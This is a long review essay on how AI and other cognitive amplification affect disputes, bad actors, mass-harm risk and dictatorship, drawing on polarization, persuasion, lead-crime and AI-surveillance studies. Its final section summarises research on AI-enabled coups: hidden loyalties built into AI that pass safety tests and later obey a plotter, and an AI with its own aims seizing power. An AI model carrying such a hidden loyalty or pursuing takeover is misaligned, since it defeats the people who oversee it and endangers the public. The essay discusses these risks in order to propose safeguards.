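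People expect their own party to agree with them and the other party to disagree. The researchers thought that a chatbot would reduce hostility most if it went against this expectation. They measured affective polarization as the gap between how warmly participants felt towards the two parties. This gap averaged 47.5 points before the conversations. The table shows how each chatbot changed the gap, compared with one that supported the participant's own party and agreed with the participant.

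| Chatbot | Change in the gap | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 points (11%) | Warmer feelings towards the other party |
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 points (7%) | Cooler feelings towards one's own party |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.0 points (6%) | Warmer feelings towards the other party |

The last result disappeared when the researchers counted only people who had noticed which side the chatbot took. The result for the disagreeing chatbot from one's own party is also less encouraging than it looks, because someone who becomes disappointed with their own party counts as less polarized even if they dislike the other party as much as ever.

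Hostility fell even though participants did not change their own position on the issue. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* that people can also stay hostile when their opinions are closer together.

When 1,627 participants answered the questions again at least four weeks later, the differences in hostility had disappeared. The only remaining effect was that people who had talked to a chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them thought their party was further from their own view. Participants had also found the surprising conversations less satisfying, so they might not choose to have more of them.

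In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people argue with an AI. Of their 527 American participants, 469 debated or discussed an issue such as postal voting with a chatbot, and 58 wrote an essay alone. Some had to argue for their own view and others against it.

Arguing for their own view with an AI chatbot made people less hostile to those who disagreed with them than arguing the other side did, although teachers often assign the other side to help students understand it. People who argued for their own view heard good opposing arguments from the chatbot, while the others had to produce such arguments themselves. The difference between how people saw those who agreed and disagreed with them fell by 0.21 standard deviations more in the first group. This effect is small.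 In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who argued for their own view would have the larger drop in hostility about 56% of the time.

Those measurements came immediately after the conversation. Over the following two weeks, people who had argued against their own view became slightly better at seeing other people's perspectives, though the researchers had not planned this analysis. Overall, talking to an AI reduced hostility no more than writing an essay did. People who defended their own view to the AI then supported democratic norms somewhat less than those who defended it in an essay, so a gentler attitude to opponents does not necessarily bring stronger support for those norms.

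### Persuasion and accuracy

AI seems to change beliefs more durably than it changes feelings. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and none false.

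This gives some support to the idea that better reasoning can settle factual disputes. Many people hold on to conspiracy theories partly because nobody has patiently answered their particular reasons for believing them. But the researchers had told the AI to argue against theories that were nearly all false, so the truth was usually its most persuasive argument, whereas a political campaign has no such reason to stay accurate.

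In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how well 19 models could persuade nearly 77,000 people in Britain on 707 political issues. Additional training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more so. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

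The same danger exists in elections. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) found in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* that chatbots could shift people's preferences between candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for their opponents. If each party uses such a chatbot on its own supporters, people could gain more arguments for their side while disagreeing more about the facts.

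### What a different design would change

Much of this evidence is about how companies and researchers set up an assistant. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one, and Kim and colleagues varied a chatbot's political party and opinion. Both experiments show that equally capable assistants can push people in opposite directions. Neither gave one group a more capable assistant than another, so they can't show how better reasoning affects conflict.

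Lawsuits are different, because any assistant that can write a competent complaint makes suing cheaper. A more candid assistant would discourage some people with weak cases, but it would also encourage people with strong cases who had doubted themselves, as in the example of the 400 workers. If an honest assistant had persuaded all 300 workers with weak claims not to file, the number of claims would still have doubled, from 50 to 100. Amplification itself therefore causes some increase in disputes wherever people have put up with real wrongs because complaining was too hard.

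The best sign that better reasoning reduces conflict is that the AI mediator could find trades, which requires working out how different priorities fit together. Costello's result also suggests that accurate, patient argument can change minds. But none of these studies measured whether people reasoned better after they stopped using the AI.

An assistant can also improve one part of a person's reasoning without improving the rest. Someone who uses it to write a legal complaint becomes much better at producing arguments, but perhaps no better at judging whether the case is worth bringing. More schooling or a higher IQ would probably improve both abilities, at least somewhat. AI assistance could do the same if users wanted an honest forecast of their chances as much as a convincing document, but people's preference for flattery suggests that many don't.

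Most of the people in these studies wanted something the other side could give them, such as an apology, a refund or unpaid wages. A mediator or an honest forecast can help them get it without a fight. Neither helps much against someone who wants to hurt other people.

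## When people who want to do harm also become more capable

A bad actor is a person or small group that wants to cause serious harm to others. Most opponents would rather settle than fight, but there may be nothing to offer someone whose aim is a massacre. Amplifying nearly everyone's cognition would make bad actors more capable too, which worried the philosophers Persson and Savulescu.

### An argument in five steps

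Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes their argument in full before attacking it. In outline, it runs:

1. Causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good.
2. As science advances, small groups and even individuals become able to harm millions of people, for example with nuclear or biological weapons. Cognitive enhancement would speed this up.
3. In a population of billions, a few people will want to use such weapons unless moral enhancement is very widespread.
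4. Nobody can yet improve people's morals that much, and this is unlikely to change soon.
5. Scientific progress is therefore "in one respect for the worse", and cognitive enhancement adds to the problem until effective moral enhancement arrives.

They use "moral enhancement" to mean making people more altruistic and fair, with drugs or genetic changes if education isn't enough. They think it should be compulsory if it is ever safe and effective.

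The words "in one respect" limit the argument, so someone who thinks science does far more good than harm can accept all five steps. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, complain that Harris overlooked this. But they also speculate, much more controversially, that technological progress became bad on balance around the middle of the twentieth century, when it gave people the means to end all worthwhile life on Earth, and that it will stay bad until people can handle those means responsibly.

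### Whether harming is easier than helping

Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save as many. Harris calls the first premise absurd and gives counterexamples. In December 2009, a passenger, Jasper Schuringa, overpowered a man who was trying to blow up a plane carrying 290 people. Schuringa may have saved nine times as many people as a gunman killed at Virginia Tech in 2007, and about as quickly. Persson and Savulescu reply that Schuringa could save those people only because someone else had put them in danger, while a killer doesn't have to wait for such an opportunity.

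Vaccines are a better counterexample, because eradicating a disease saves lives every year from then on. But the World Health Organization's campaign against smallpox took ten years and had to reach every country, whereas colonists spread the disease without understanding what caused it. Persson and Savulescu compare a human life to a house of cards, because removing any one card brings it down.

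Cognitive amplification does seem to increase the harm one person can do alone. That doesn't mean harm will outweigh good overall, because far more people want to help than to kill, and they can build on each other's work in the open, as they did to eradicate smallpox.

Benson-Tilsen accepts that doing harm is easier, but argues that if good outcomes take more understanding than bad ones, extra intelligence should mostly benefit people who are trying to do good. For example, anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but surgery requires knowing where to cut and what to do next.

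This argument is convincing when bad actors already have the means to do harm. A driver who wants to hit a crowd gains nothing from being cleverer. The argument is much less convincing for weapons that are still hard to make, because that difficulty protects everyone else. Amplification is therefore most dangerous when a harmful task is slightly too hard for most of the people who want to do it.

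### The cost of waiting

Fenton argues in *The perils of failing to enhance* that Persson and Savulescu undervalue what science could still do. They compare scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of winning a little, because they think our lives are already good. Fenton replies that many people's lives are not good, and that people facing disease or crop failure could gain a great deal.

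Fenton also points out that humanity might not survive without enhancement. Cleverer scientists, economists and politicians might deal with climate change in time, for example. Harris adds the threats of asteroids and new diseases, and notes that people die waiting for cures that faster research would have found.

Moral enhancement is a scientific project, so slowing science would delay it. Persson and Savulescu accept this and deny that they want a pause. They ask why we can't have both cognitive and moral enhancement, with some of the accelerated research going into the latter.

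Gordon and Ragonese propose doing this in two stages. At first, only researchers working on moral enhancement would receive new forms of cognitive enhancement. Once they had found a safe and effective method, anyone else who wanted to be cleverer would have to accept moral enhancement first. A clinic could enforce this rule for a drug or an implant, but it would be much harder to enforce for AI assistants that people already use.

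### A simple model of attacks

These arguments are hard to weigh without some idea of how the quantities interact. A simple model is:

expected successful attacks = population × share willing × share able × (1 − share stopped)

Suppose that 1 in 10 million of the world's 8 billion people would be willing to attempt mass murder in a given year. That is 800 people. If 1 in 1,000 of them is able to do it and nobody stops them, we should expect 0.8 attacks a year. These numbers are invented, but the real number of attacks also depends on how many people are willing, what share of them are able, and how many are stopped.

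Suppose amplification makes ten times as many people able. The expected number rises to 8, and defenders have to stop 90% of attempts to bring it back to 0.8. The table shows how this changes with the share of people who are willing.

| Share willing | People willing | Attacks if 1 in 1,000 are able | Attacks if 1 in 100 are able | Share to stop to get from the higher figure to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
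| 1 in 100 million | 80 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0% |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | 0.8 | 8 | 90% |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 8 | 80 | 99% |

A tenfold fall in willingness to do harm exactly cancels a tenfold rise in the ability to do it. To offset the same rise through defence alone, defenders who were already stopping some attacks would have to stop more than 90% of them. Those who used to stop half would need to stop 95%, and those who used to stop 90% would need to stop 99%.

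A small amount of cognitive amplification might make ten times as many people able to build the weapon. If building it required only an IQ of about 146, which 1 in 1,000 people now have, raising everyone's IQ by 11 or 12 points would make 1 in 100 people able to do it. Bostrom and Roache report a slightly larger IQ gap between iodine-deficient populations and others. Real weapons also require materials, money and patience, so the number of people able to build one would probably grow less than tenfold. Intelligence alone can't replace dangerous materials, which is a good reason to control them.

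The average number of attacks is also a poor guide to risk if one attack could be catastrophic. If attacks are independent, an average of 0.8 a year means a 55% chance of at least one in a year, and an average of 8 makes at least one almost certain. Starting from an average of 8, defenders would have to stop nearly 99.9% of attempts to reduce that chance to 1%.

The model also leaves out accidents. Harris cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that a "global village" will have its village idiots and that one could be too many. If 1 in 1,000 people (8 million) were able to cause a disaster, and each had a 1 in 10 million chance of causing one by mistake in a given year, accidents would add as many disasters as malice did in the original example. Better reasoning should make each person more careful, which supports Harris, but it could also lead more people to work with dangerous technology.

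### Whether defenders can keep up

Benson-Tilsen's argument about moral majorities is, in effect, that amplification raises both the share of would-be wrongdoers who can do harm and the share who are stopped. The argument depends on wide access. If only a few people have a powerful technology, bad actors might capture it and get around the rules, or those few might be tempted to misuse it.

Suppose amplification multiplies the numbers of capable attackers and capable investigators by ten. Each plot used to face one investigator, and now faces ten who work independently. If an investigator has a 30% chance of noticing a given plot, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 3%. Successful attacks fall from 0.56 a year to 0.23, even though there are ten times as many attempts. But if each investigator has only a 10% chance, successful attacks rise from 0.72 a year to 2.8.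 At about 23%, the number of successful attacks stays the same.

So the majority can win this race without being cleverer than the attackers, as long as the extra investigators notice different things. Ten people who monitor the same messages will all miss a plotter who never sends any. The model's result also depends on somebody assigning the newly capable people to defence, which takes money and time.

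### Attack and defence in computer security

In computer security, attackers and defenders need much the same skill because both try to be the first to find flaws in a program, either to break in or to repair them. AI that is good at finding flaws therefore makes both sides more capable.

But a repair protects only the people who install it. An attacker can use a new tool the day it comes out, while a hospital or a small firm may take months to update its computers. This fits the worry that institutions adapt more slowly than abilities grow.

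Suppose AI doubles the number of flaws that people find in a year, while the share that attackers exploit stays the same. Attackers would then exploit twice as many flaws, and defenders would have to halve that share to keep the number where it was. On the other hand, people can fix the flaws that get reported, and some of these flaws would have stayed undetected without AI.

Many more people are willing to steal data than to commit mass murder, since stealing data is profitable. Most victims of computer crime can also repair their systems afterwards, so defenders can learn from attacks that succeed, but they might not get another chance after an engineered pandemic.

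### Whether ability changes what people want

So far we have assumed that the share of people willing to do harm stays fixed, but amplification might change it. If cleverer people are much less inclined to violence, the danger could shrink even as abilities grow.

In Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good*, science journalist Ronald Bailey argues from history that this is likely. England's murder rate fell from 24 per 100,000 people in 1300 to 0.6 in recent times. Americans gained about 22 IQ points between 1932 and 2002, and wars between countries became less common over roughly the same period. But schooling also spread, and many other things changed. Clauset's work also shows how little anyone can infer from a few quiet decades. Even a real fall in ordinary murder is weak evidence about the few people who would kill millions. Persson and Savulescu accept that violence has declined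 but say that more powerful weapons counteract this, since a single outbreak could now end life on Earth.

Some hatred rests on mistakes, which better reasoning could correct. Harris gives the example of racism, which usually involves false beliefs about other groups, and notes that education and public disapproval have reduced it. Carter and Gordon (2014) go further in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, arguing that cognitive and moral enhancement can't be cleanly separated, because a person needs certain moral goods to flourish intellectually.

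Persson and Savulescu agree that knowledge helps against racism, but think people who know racism is false can still react with hostility to outsiders. They suspect that tolerance is often a façade, and point to the violence in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. People can also know what is right without wanting to do it. Thinking harder might change the mind of someone who plans an attack out of a false belief, but it might only help someone who enjoys cruelty plan the attack better.

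Gary Becker's economic theory gives another reason to expect less crime. It holds that people commit crimes when the expected gain exceeds what they stand to lose. Better reasoning helps people get good jobs with good prospects, which gives them more to lose from prison. That could well reduce burglary and street robbery, but it is much less likely to deter someone planning an attack in which they expect to die.

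### What leaded petrol can and can't show

Researchers can't run an experiment that lowers children's intelligence to see whether they become violent, but leaded petrol exposed children to lead, which damages developing brains. *How Much Would Reducing Lead Exposure Improve Children's Learning*, a review of earlier studies by Crawfurd, Todd and colleagues, estimates that learning falls by 0.12 standard deviations each time the lead in a child's blood rises about 2.7-fold. If children who grew up with less lead also committed fewer crimes as adults, higher ability might be the reason.

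Simply comparing children with more and less lead exposure would be misleading because, as Brookings' *New evidence that lead exposure increases crime* explains, the more exposed children also tend to have worse schools, nutrition and health care. Economists therefore look for a natural experiment, an event that changed something for some people but not for similar others, to estimate its effect. The United States began removing lead from petrol in the 1970s, and exposure fell by different amounts in different states. Reyes (2007), in *Environmental Policy as Social Policy?*, used those differences to estimate how childhood exposure affects crime.

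*The Lead-Crime Hypothesis* (Higney, Hanley and Moro, 2022) combined 542 estimates from 24 studies and found that the literature overstated the effect of lead on crime because of publication bias, as studies with striking results were more likely to appear in print. In the final figures (Higney, 2023), a 10% reduction in lead is associated with about 0.9% less crime, and the removal of lead may explain 7 to 28% of the fall in American homicide. Some researchers have credited falling lead levels with as much as 90% of the decline in violent crime.

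Even this may be too high. After allowing for other factors, the correlation between lead and crime across all the studies was 0.16 on a scale from −1 to 1. In the studies with the best designs, such as natural experiments, it was only 0.01, which is hard to distinguish from zero.

Even a clear effect of lead on crime would not show that cognitive ability was responsible. Shaffer, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Lead exposure and antisocial behavior*, note growing evidence that lead also affects aggression and conduct disorders, and other research links it to impulsiveness. Higney and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by comparing types of crime. If lead worked through poor schooling and low wages, it should mainly increase theft, and if through aggression, mainly violence. They found no sign that the effect differed between the two.

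If self-control is what matters, a drug or an AI assistant that improved only reasoning would not reduce crime. Any reduction would also be far too small to offset a large rise in ability. Higney and colleagues' working paper suggests that lower lead exposure cut American homicide by about 10% from its peak. In the model, a 10% cut in the share of people willing to attack would reduce the expected number of attacks from 8 to 7.2. Getting back to 0.8 would take a 90% cut.

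### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We can't uninvent a technology, and Bostrom thinks we have avoided a black ball by luck.

Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered that anyone could make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard couldn't have kept this secret for long, since other physicists would have found it too, and governments could hardly have confiscated all the glass in the world. Sooner or later, some people would have blown up cities out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what would happen. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms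 of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The present world would be vulnerable because police can't reliably stop every plot, countries can't reliably solve shared problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

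Amplification would let people invent things faster. This could bring forward both a technology that by default destroys civilization and inventions that protect against it, so a great deal depends on which come first. Bostrom discusses four ways to protect a world that is vulnerable to such a technology.

Stopping all invention would be close to impossible, and Bostrom considers permanent stagnation a catastrophe in itself. It is more realistic to slow dangerous research and speed up protective research, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks. But if defence remains harder than attack, this only buys time, and it is often hard to tell in advance which research is dangerous.

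Bostrom is pessimistic about using moral enhancement to reduce the number of people who want to do harm. Halving the number who would destroy civilisation might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a new technology would require. Suppose there are 1,000 such people, and the number needed is as likely to lie between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4, and so on up to 1,000. Halving the group would protect us only if the number needed fell in the last of these roughly ten ranges. By the same reasoning, ten times as many capable attackers would raise the risk by about a third rather than tenfold, so the risk depends mostly on whether the technology exists at all.

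Bostrom imagines a system of preventive policing in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI monitors the footage and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. This would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world output.

Even perfect policing at home can't stop a government that wants to use a weapon itself. Bostrom therefore thinks the world would also need global governance, meaning a reliable way to make states cooperate when their security is at stake. Fearon's commitment problem suggests this would be hard to set up, since each state would have to give up power it might later need.

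The obvious objection to the tags is that they would end private life. Rees doubted that we could protect civilisation without giving up too much privacy and individuality, and Harris would rather risk death than lose freedom. People can reasonably accept that risk for themselves, but it is harder to justify to everyone else an attack might kill. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay that criticises these remedies, defends Bostrom by pointing out that the case for total surveillance applies only if a sufficiently terrible technology exists. Bostrom deliberately says almost nothing about the drawbacks because they are already well known.

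Such a system would also flag many innocent people. If it wrongly flagged 1 person in 1,000, it would produce 8 million false alarms while looking for 800 dangerous people, so about 1 alarm in 10,000 would be genuine. Officers would have to investigate them all or start ignoring them. Better software would reduce the errors, but plotters who had also become more capable would learn what triggers an alarm.

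Finally, somebody has to run the system. In Bostrom's example, AI and human overseers watch the officers to prevent abuse. But a government that also controlled the overseers could use the tags to find its critics, and amplification would then have given the most dangerous bad actor much better tools.

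## Whether amplification strengthens dictators or the people they rule

A dictator depends on soldiers and officials to arrest protesters, censor newspapers and collect taxes, and they could refuse. A dictator also needs to control what people know, because citizens who learn how badly the government performs may turn against it. Dictators also benefit when citizens find it hard to act together, since a lone protester usually goes to prison but a million protesters can bring down a government. Amplification affects all three of these conditions, and it can help either the dictator or the citizens.

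### Hidden discontent

Almost nobody expected the Iranian revolution. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, was still telling close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Lenin made a similar mistake in early 1917, weeks before the Tsar fell, when he said in a speech in Switzerland that people his age would die before the revolution came.

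*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) explains such surprises by the difference between what people want privately and what they support in public. People who dislike their government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, which keeps the opposition looking weak, even to them.

In Kuran's model, people choose which side to support in public by weighing the rewards each side offers against their dislike of pretending to hold a view they don't hold. Each side can offer better rewards when it has more supporters. The model leaves out how much better life would be after a revolution, because one person has almost no influence over whether it happens.

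Suppose that supporting a side earns 10 points multiplied by the share of people you expect to support it, and that being honest earns up to 5 more. If you completely oppose the ruler and expect a share *S* of the population to speak out, joining them earns 10*S* + 5 points and staying loyal earns 10(1 − *S*), so you speak out once *S* passes 25%. Someone with no preference waits for 50%, and a sincere supporter of the ruler changes sides only at 75%.

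Suppose everyone in a country completely opposes the ruler but expects only 20% of people to say so. Nobody speaks out. If a trustworthy anonymous poll raised that expectation to 30%, everyone would speak out. Better reasoning about the ruler's faults would make no difference, since people already know them. Amplification would help only if it made people better at working out what their neighbours think, or gave them a safe way to find out.

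The ruler can use amplification too. If AI surveillance adds an expected punishment of 6 points for speaking out, even people who completely oppose the ruler will wait until they expect 55% of people to join them, so the poll showing 30% would change nothing.

### How one person can decide the size of a protest

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives an example of how small differences between people can have large effects. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join a protest before that person will. A square holds 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 have joined.

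If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody else is willing to join just one person, so the protest ends with one protester. Granovetter imagines newspapers describing a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical.

More generally, let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is at or below *x*. If a share *r* is protesting now, the share protesting a moment later is *F*(*r*), and the protest stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Suppose the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is 12, about 4 people end up protesting, but if it is 13, practically everyone does. Amplification could therefore set off a revolt just by making people's opinions more varied, even if the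 average citizen stayed as cautious as before.

Better knowledge of other people's views could start a protest in the second crowd. One of the people with threshold 2 might learn that many others were nearly ready to join and decide that one companion was enough, and the rest would follow. But knowledge could also prevent a protest. The person with threshold 0 might learn that nobody would follow and decide that breaking a window was pointless.

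The police could use the same knowledge. If they detained the person with threshold 10 in the first crowd, the protest would stop at 10 people. Without knowing whom to detain, they might have to arrest dozens. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) notes that authorities in Russia and Morocco use short preventive detentions to disrupt opposition events, and that surveillance technology has made it easier to pick out troublemakers before they act.

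The outcome in real crowds probably depends less on exactly who is present than it does in Granovetter's model, because people sometimes act on impulse. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour reduces this dependence. If each of the 99 bystanders in the second crowd has a 1% chance of joining on impulse, there is a 63% chance that at least one will, which is enough to bring in everybody else. In the Warwick experiments, abler students cooperated more because they made fewer slips. But in a crowd like this, a slip helps cooperation start, so a population that thought more carefully might find it harder to begin a revolt.

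### When a bigger crowd keeps people at home

Both models assume that people are more willing to protest when they expect others to. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), using the march that Hong Kong's democrats held every 1 July. A week before one march, the researchers asked more than 1,200 university students whether they planned to go and how many of their classmates they thought would. The day before the march, the researchers told a random selection of the students how many of those surveyed had said they planned to go.

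The students did the opposite of what the models predict. Those who had underestimated how many classmates planned to march became less likely to go once they expected a bigger turnout, while those who had overestimated it became more likely to go. Some may have reasoned that a big march didn't need them, much as people skip voting when their side is sure to win. Students also thought a larger march made a crackdown more likely. Some may have wanted to show their commitment by turning up when few others would.

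Cantoni and colleagues think this pattern is most likely where protests are part of a long-running movement and the government protects some basic rights, as Hong Kong's did at the time. In a single confrontation that will end with the dictator falling or the movement crushed, people may well be more willing to protest if they expect others to join. Kuran's account therefore seems a better guide to harsh dictatorships, but the experiment shows that telling people how many others agree with them won't always lead them to protest.

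### Rule by manipulated information

Many recent dictators have relied less on terror than their predecessors. Guriev and Treisman collected data on rulers of non-democracies who took power after 1945 and lasted at least five years. More than ten political killings a year took place under 62% of those who took power in the 1980s, compared with 28% of those who did so in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59% for the 1970s group to 16% for the 2000s group. Reporting of abuses has improved, so the real declines may be larger.

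Guriev and Treisman argue that these "informational autocrats" survive by persuading citizens that they are competent. They hold elections, talk about economic growth and public services, and quietly manage the media. Violence would undermine their image of competence. When an aide suggested death threats against a television magnate, Vladimiro Montesinos, Peru's intelligence chief, instead stripped the man of his citizenship so that he would lose his station under the rules on foreign ownership.

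A ruler who hides failures can fool even citizens who reason correctly. Suppose citizens initially think their ruler is equally likely to be competent or incompetent. Suppose also that a competent ruler has no failures to hide, and that an incompetent one hides them 80% of the time. A citizen who hears of no failures should conclude that the ruler is competent with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), or about 56%. If citizens keep any ruler who is more likely than not to be competent, four out of five incompetent rulers will stay in power.

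If amplification helps citizens uncover failures, so that only 20% of incompetent rulers can hide theirs, only that 20% will survive. But citizens will trust these survivors more than before, because a ruler with no known failures is now 83% likely to be competent.

*A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020) presents a formal model in which citizens judge the ruler's competence by their own living standards and by what an informed elite tells them through independent media. The ruler can pay for propaganda, censor the media, buy off the elite or equip the police to put down revolts. Taxes fund these measures, but they also lower living standards, which gives citizens another reason to suspect that the ruler is incompetent.

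Broad amplification should make the informed elite more expensive to buy off, because it would be larger. Keeping 100,000 people quiet with favours worth $1,000 each costs $100 million a year, while keeping 10 million quiet costs $10 billion. Censorship also becomes harder when more people can work out what the news has left out. A ruler who can no longer fool or bribe the public has to govern better, share power or use force.

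### Concession or repression

History gives some reason to hope for concessions. Education levels have risen sharply in many non-democracies, and Guriev and Treisman find that this rise is correlated with the fall in state violence. They think educated people are harder to control by crude repression. But they also mention the end of the Cold War, international pressure and new technology as possible causes, and don't claim to have separated their effects.

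Opinion surveys fit the idea that education makes people harder to fool. Highly educated people are more likely than others to approve of their government in democracies, but in authoritarian states they tend to be more critical of it and more aware of media censorship. This may be because they can see through propaganda, although schools in authoritarian states can also teach loyalty.

A ruler can also go back to open force. After the 2016 coup attempt, the Turkish government detained tens of thousands of people, which Guriev and Treisman suggest may have been a return to overt dictatorship.

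Rulers who have killed many people have the most to fear from giving up power. Guriev and Treisman found that in the year after leaving office, 36% of authoritarian leaders with no recorded political killings went into exile or prison or died, compared with 86% of those with more than 10,000 killings a year. A brutal ruler could reasonably conclude that the killings caused these outcomes, though the figures don't prove it. The opposition might promise a safe retirement, but it could break the promise once the ruler had no army, which is another case of Fearon's commitment problem. A better-informed public is therefore more likely to win concessions from a ruler who has killed few people than from one who has killed thousands.

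All this assumes that amplification makes people better informed about politics. If the amplification comes from AI assistants, the ruler may control them. A government could allow an assistant that is excellent at chemistry and tax returns but consistently misleads people about the president. People would then become more productive without becoming harder to rule. The British persuasion experiments suggest that such an assistant could be quite convincing even when it is inaccurate.

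### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on what AI does for a dictatorship comes from China. For *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats from 2014 to 2020. They also searched about 3 million government contracts for purchases of facial-recognition AI by local police and other security agencies.

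When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, these agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more AI in the next quarter.

It is harder to find out whether the AI worked, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Places with more AI might therefore have more protests even if the AI prevents some of them. Conditions such as rain and thunder affect whether people turn out to protest, especially on days when there is unrest elsewhere in the country, so Beraja and colleagues used 18 weather variables to predict when a place was likely to have unrest. They then checked whether protest-friendly weather had less effect where the police already owned more AI.

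Where police had an average amount of AI, weather one standard deviation more favorable to protest than normal raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where police had one standard deviation more AI, the same weather raised unrest by about 0.69 standard deviations, a quarter less. A similar rise in the combined stock of AI and high-resolution cameras reduced the weather's effect by at least half. Cameras alone did not effectively suppress unrest.

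The main estimate falls just short of statistical significance, but reaches it once Beraja and colleagues control for population. The weather was random but the amount of AI was not, so places with more AI may have differed in other ways. To check this, they looked at AI bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies. It had no clear effect on unrest, which makes it less likely that places with more AI were calmer simply because they were well run or technologically advanced. The researchers don't claim that China's political stability comes mainly from AI, and their data end before capable chatbots existed.

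Buying AI also led police departments to hire fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of those hires worked at desks instead of on patrol. The government therefore needed fewer officers on the street who might sympathise with a crowd.

Suppressing unrest then helped improve the technology. Within two years of winning a security contract in an area with recent unrest, AI companies had produced about 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting, which could give other governments the same tools.

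### Seizing power with few helpers

Facial recognition lets a ruler manage with fewer police. More advanced AI might let a small group manage with almost no human helpers. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that this could make coups possible even in established democracies.

A coup currently needs many people to cooperate. Suppose 20 commanders must all obey an illegal order, and each has a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is only 12%. If AI systems that always obey replace 15 of them, the chance rises to 59%. Real commanders watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent, but a plotter who needs fewer people still faces fewer possible refusals.

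Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways this could happen. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI loyal to one person. Someone at an AI company could build in a secret loyalty, so that military robots pass every safety test and later take orders from the plotter. Or a few insiders could keep sole access to an AI better than any human at strategy, hacking and weapons design, and use it to gain power until nobody can stop them.

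They propose that AI companies forbid their systems to help with coups, enforce this with technical safeguards, have outsiders check for hidden loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several parties. They also propose that governments require official AI to follow the law, supervise AI companies more closely, and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. For example, suppose each supplier has a 10% chance of having built in a loyalty to the same plotter. If the army depends on one supplier, the risk is 10%. If it uses three and a coup needs the systems of at least two, the risk is under 3%, provided the suppliers are independent.

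MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also recommend spreading control, by keeping data centres and the main parts of the chip industry distributed across democratic countries and by preserving many parties' access to the best AI. They think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, which would leave institutions little time to react. Some remedies, such as agreements to share power, may be feasible only before this happens, because a group with a decisive lead has no reason to sign one.

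These safeguards are much better at protecting a democracy than at freeing people from a dictatorship. A rule that government AI must follow the law does little good where the ruler writes the law and appoints the judges. Sharing powerful AI also makes it harder to keep it from people who want to commit mass murder. But the two aims are partly compatible, because preventing a coup doesn't require giving everyone access. It may be enough for the legislature, the courts and rival agencies to have systems as capable as the president's.

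Plotters would also be taking a large risk, because they would have to trust their AI completely after dismissing or bypassing the people who could have kept it under control. If the AI had aims of its own, it might take power instead. This gives a careful plotter a reason to hesitate, but an overconfident one would expose everybody else to the risk of both a coup and an AI takeover.

Nobody has yet seized a country this way, so the argument rests on reasoning about incentives and forecasts of what AI will be able to do. It also applies only to amplification by AI, because AI can do the work of a dictator's officers. Schooling or a drug that made everyone cleverer would leave the dictator just as dependent on other people. Abler officers might carry out orders better, but they would also be better at plotting against the ruler.

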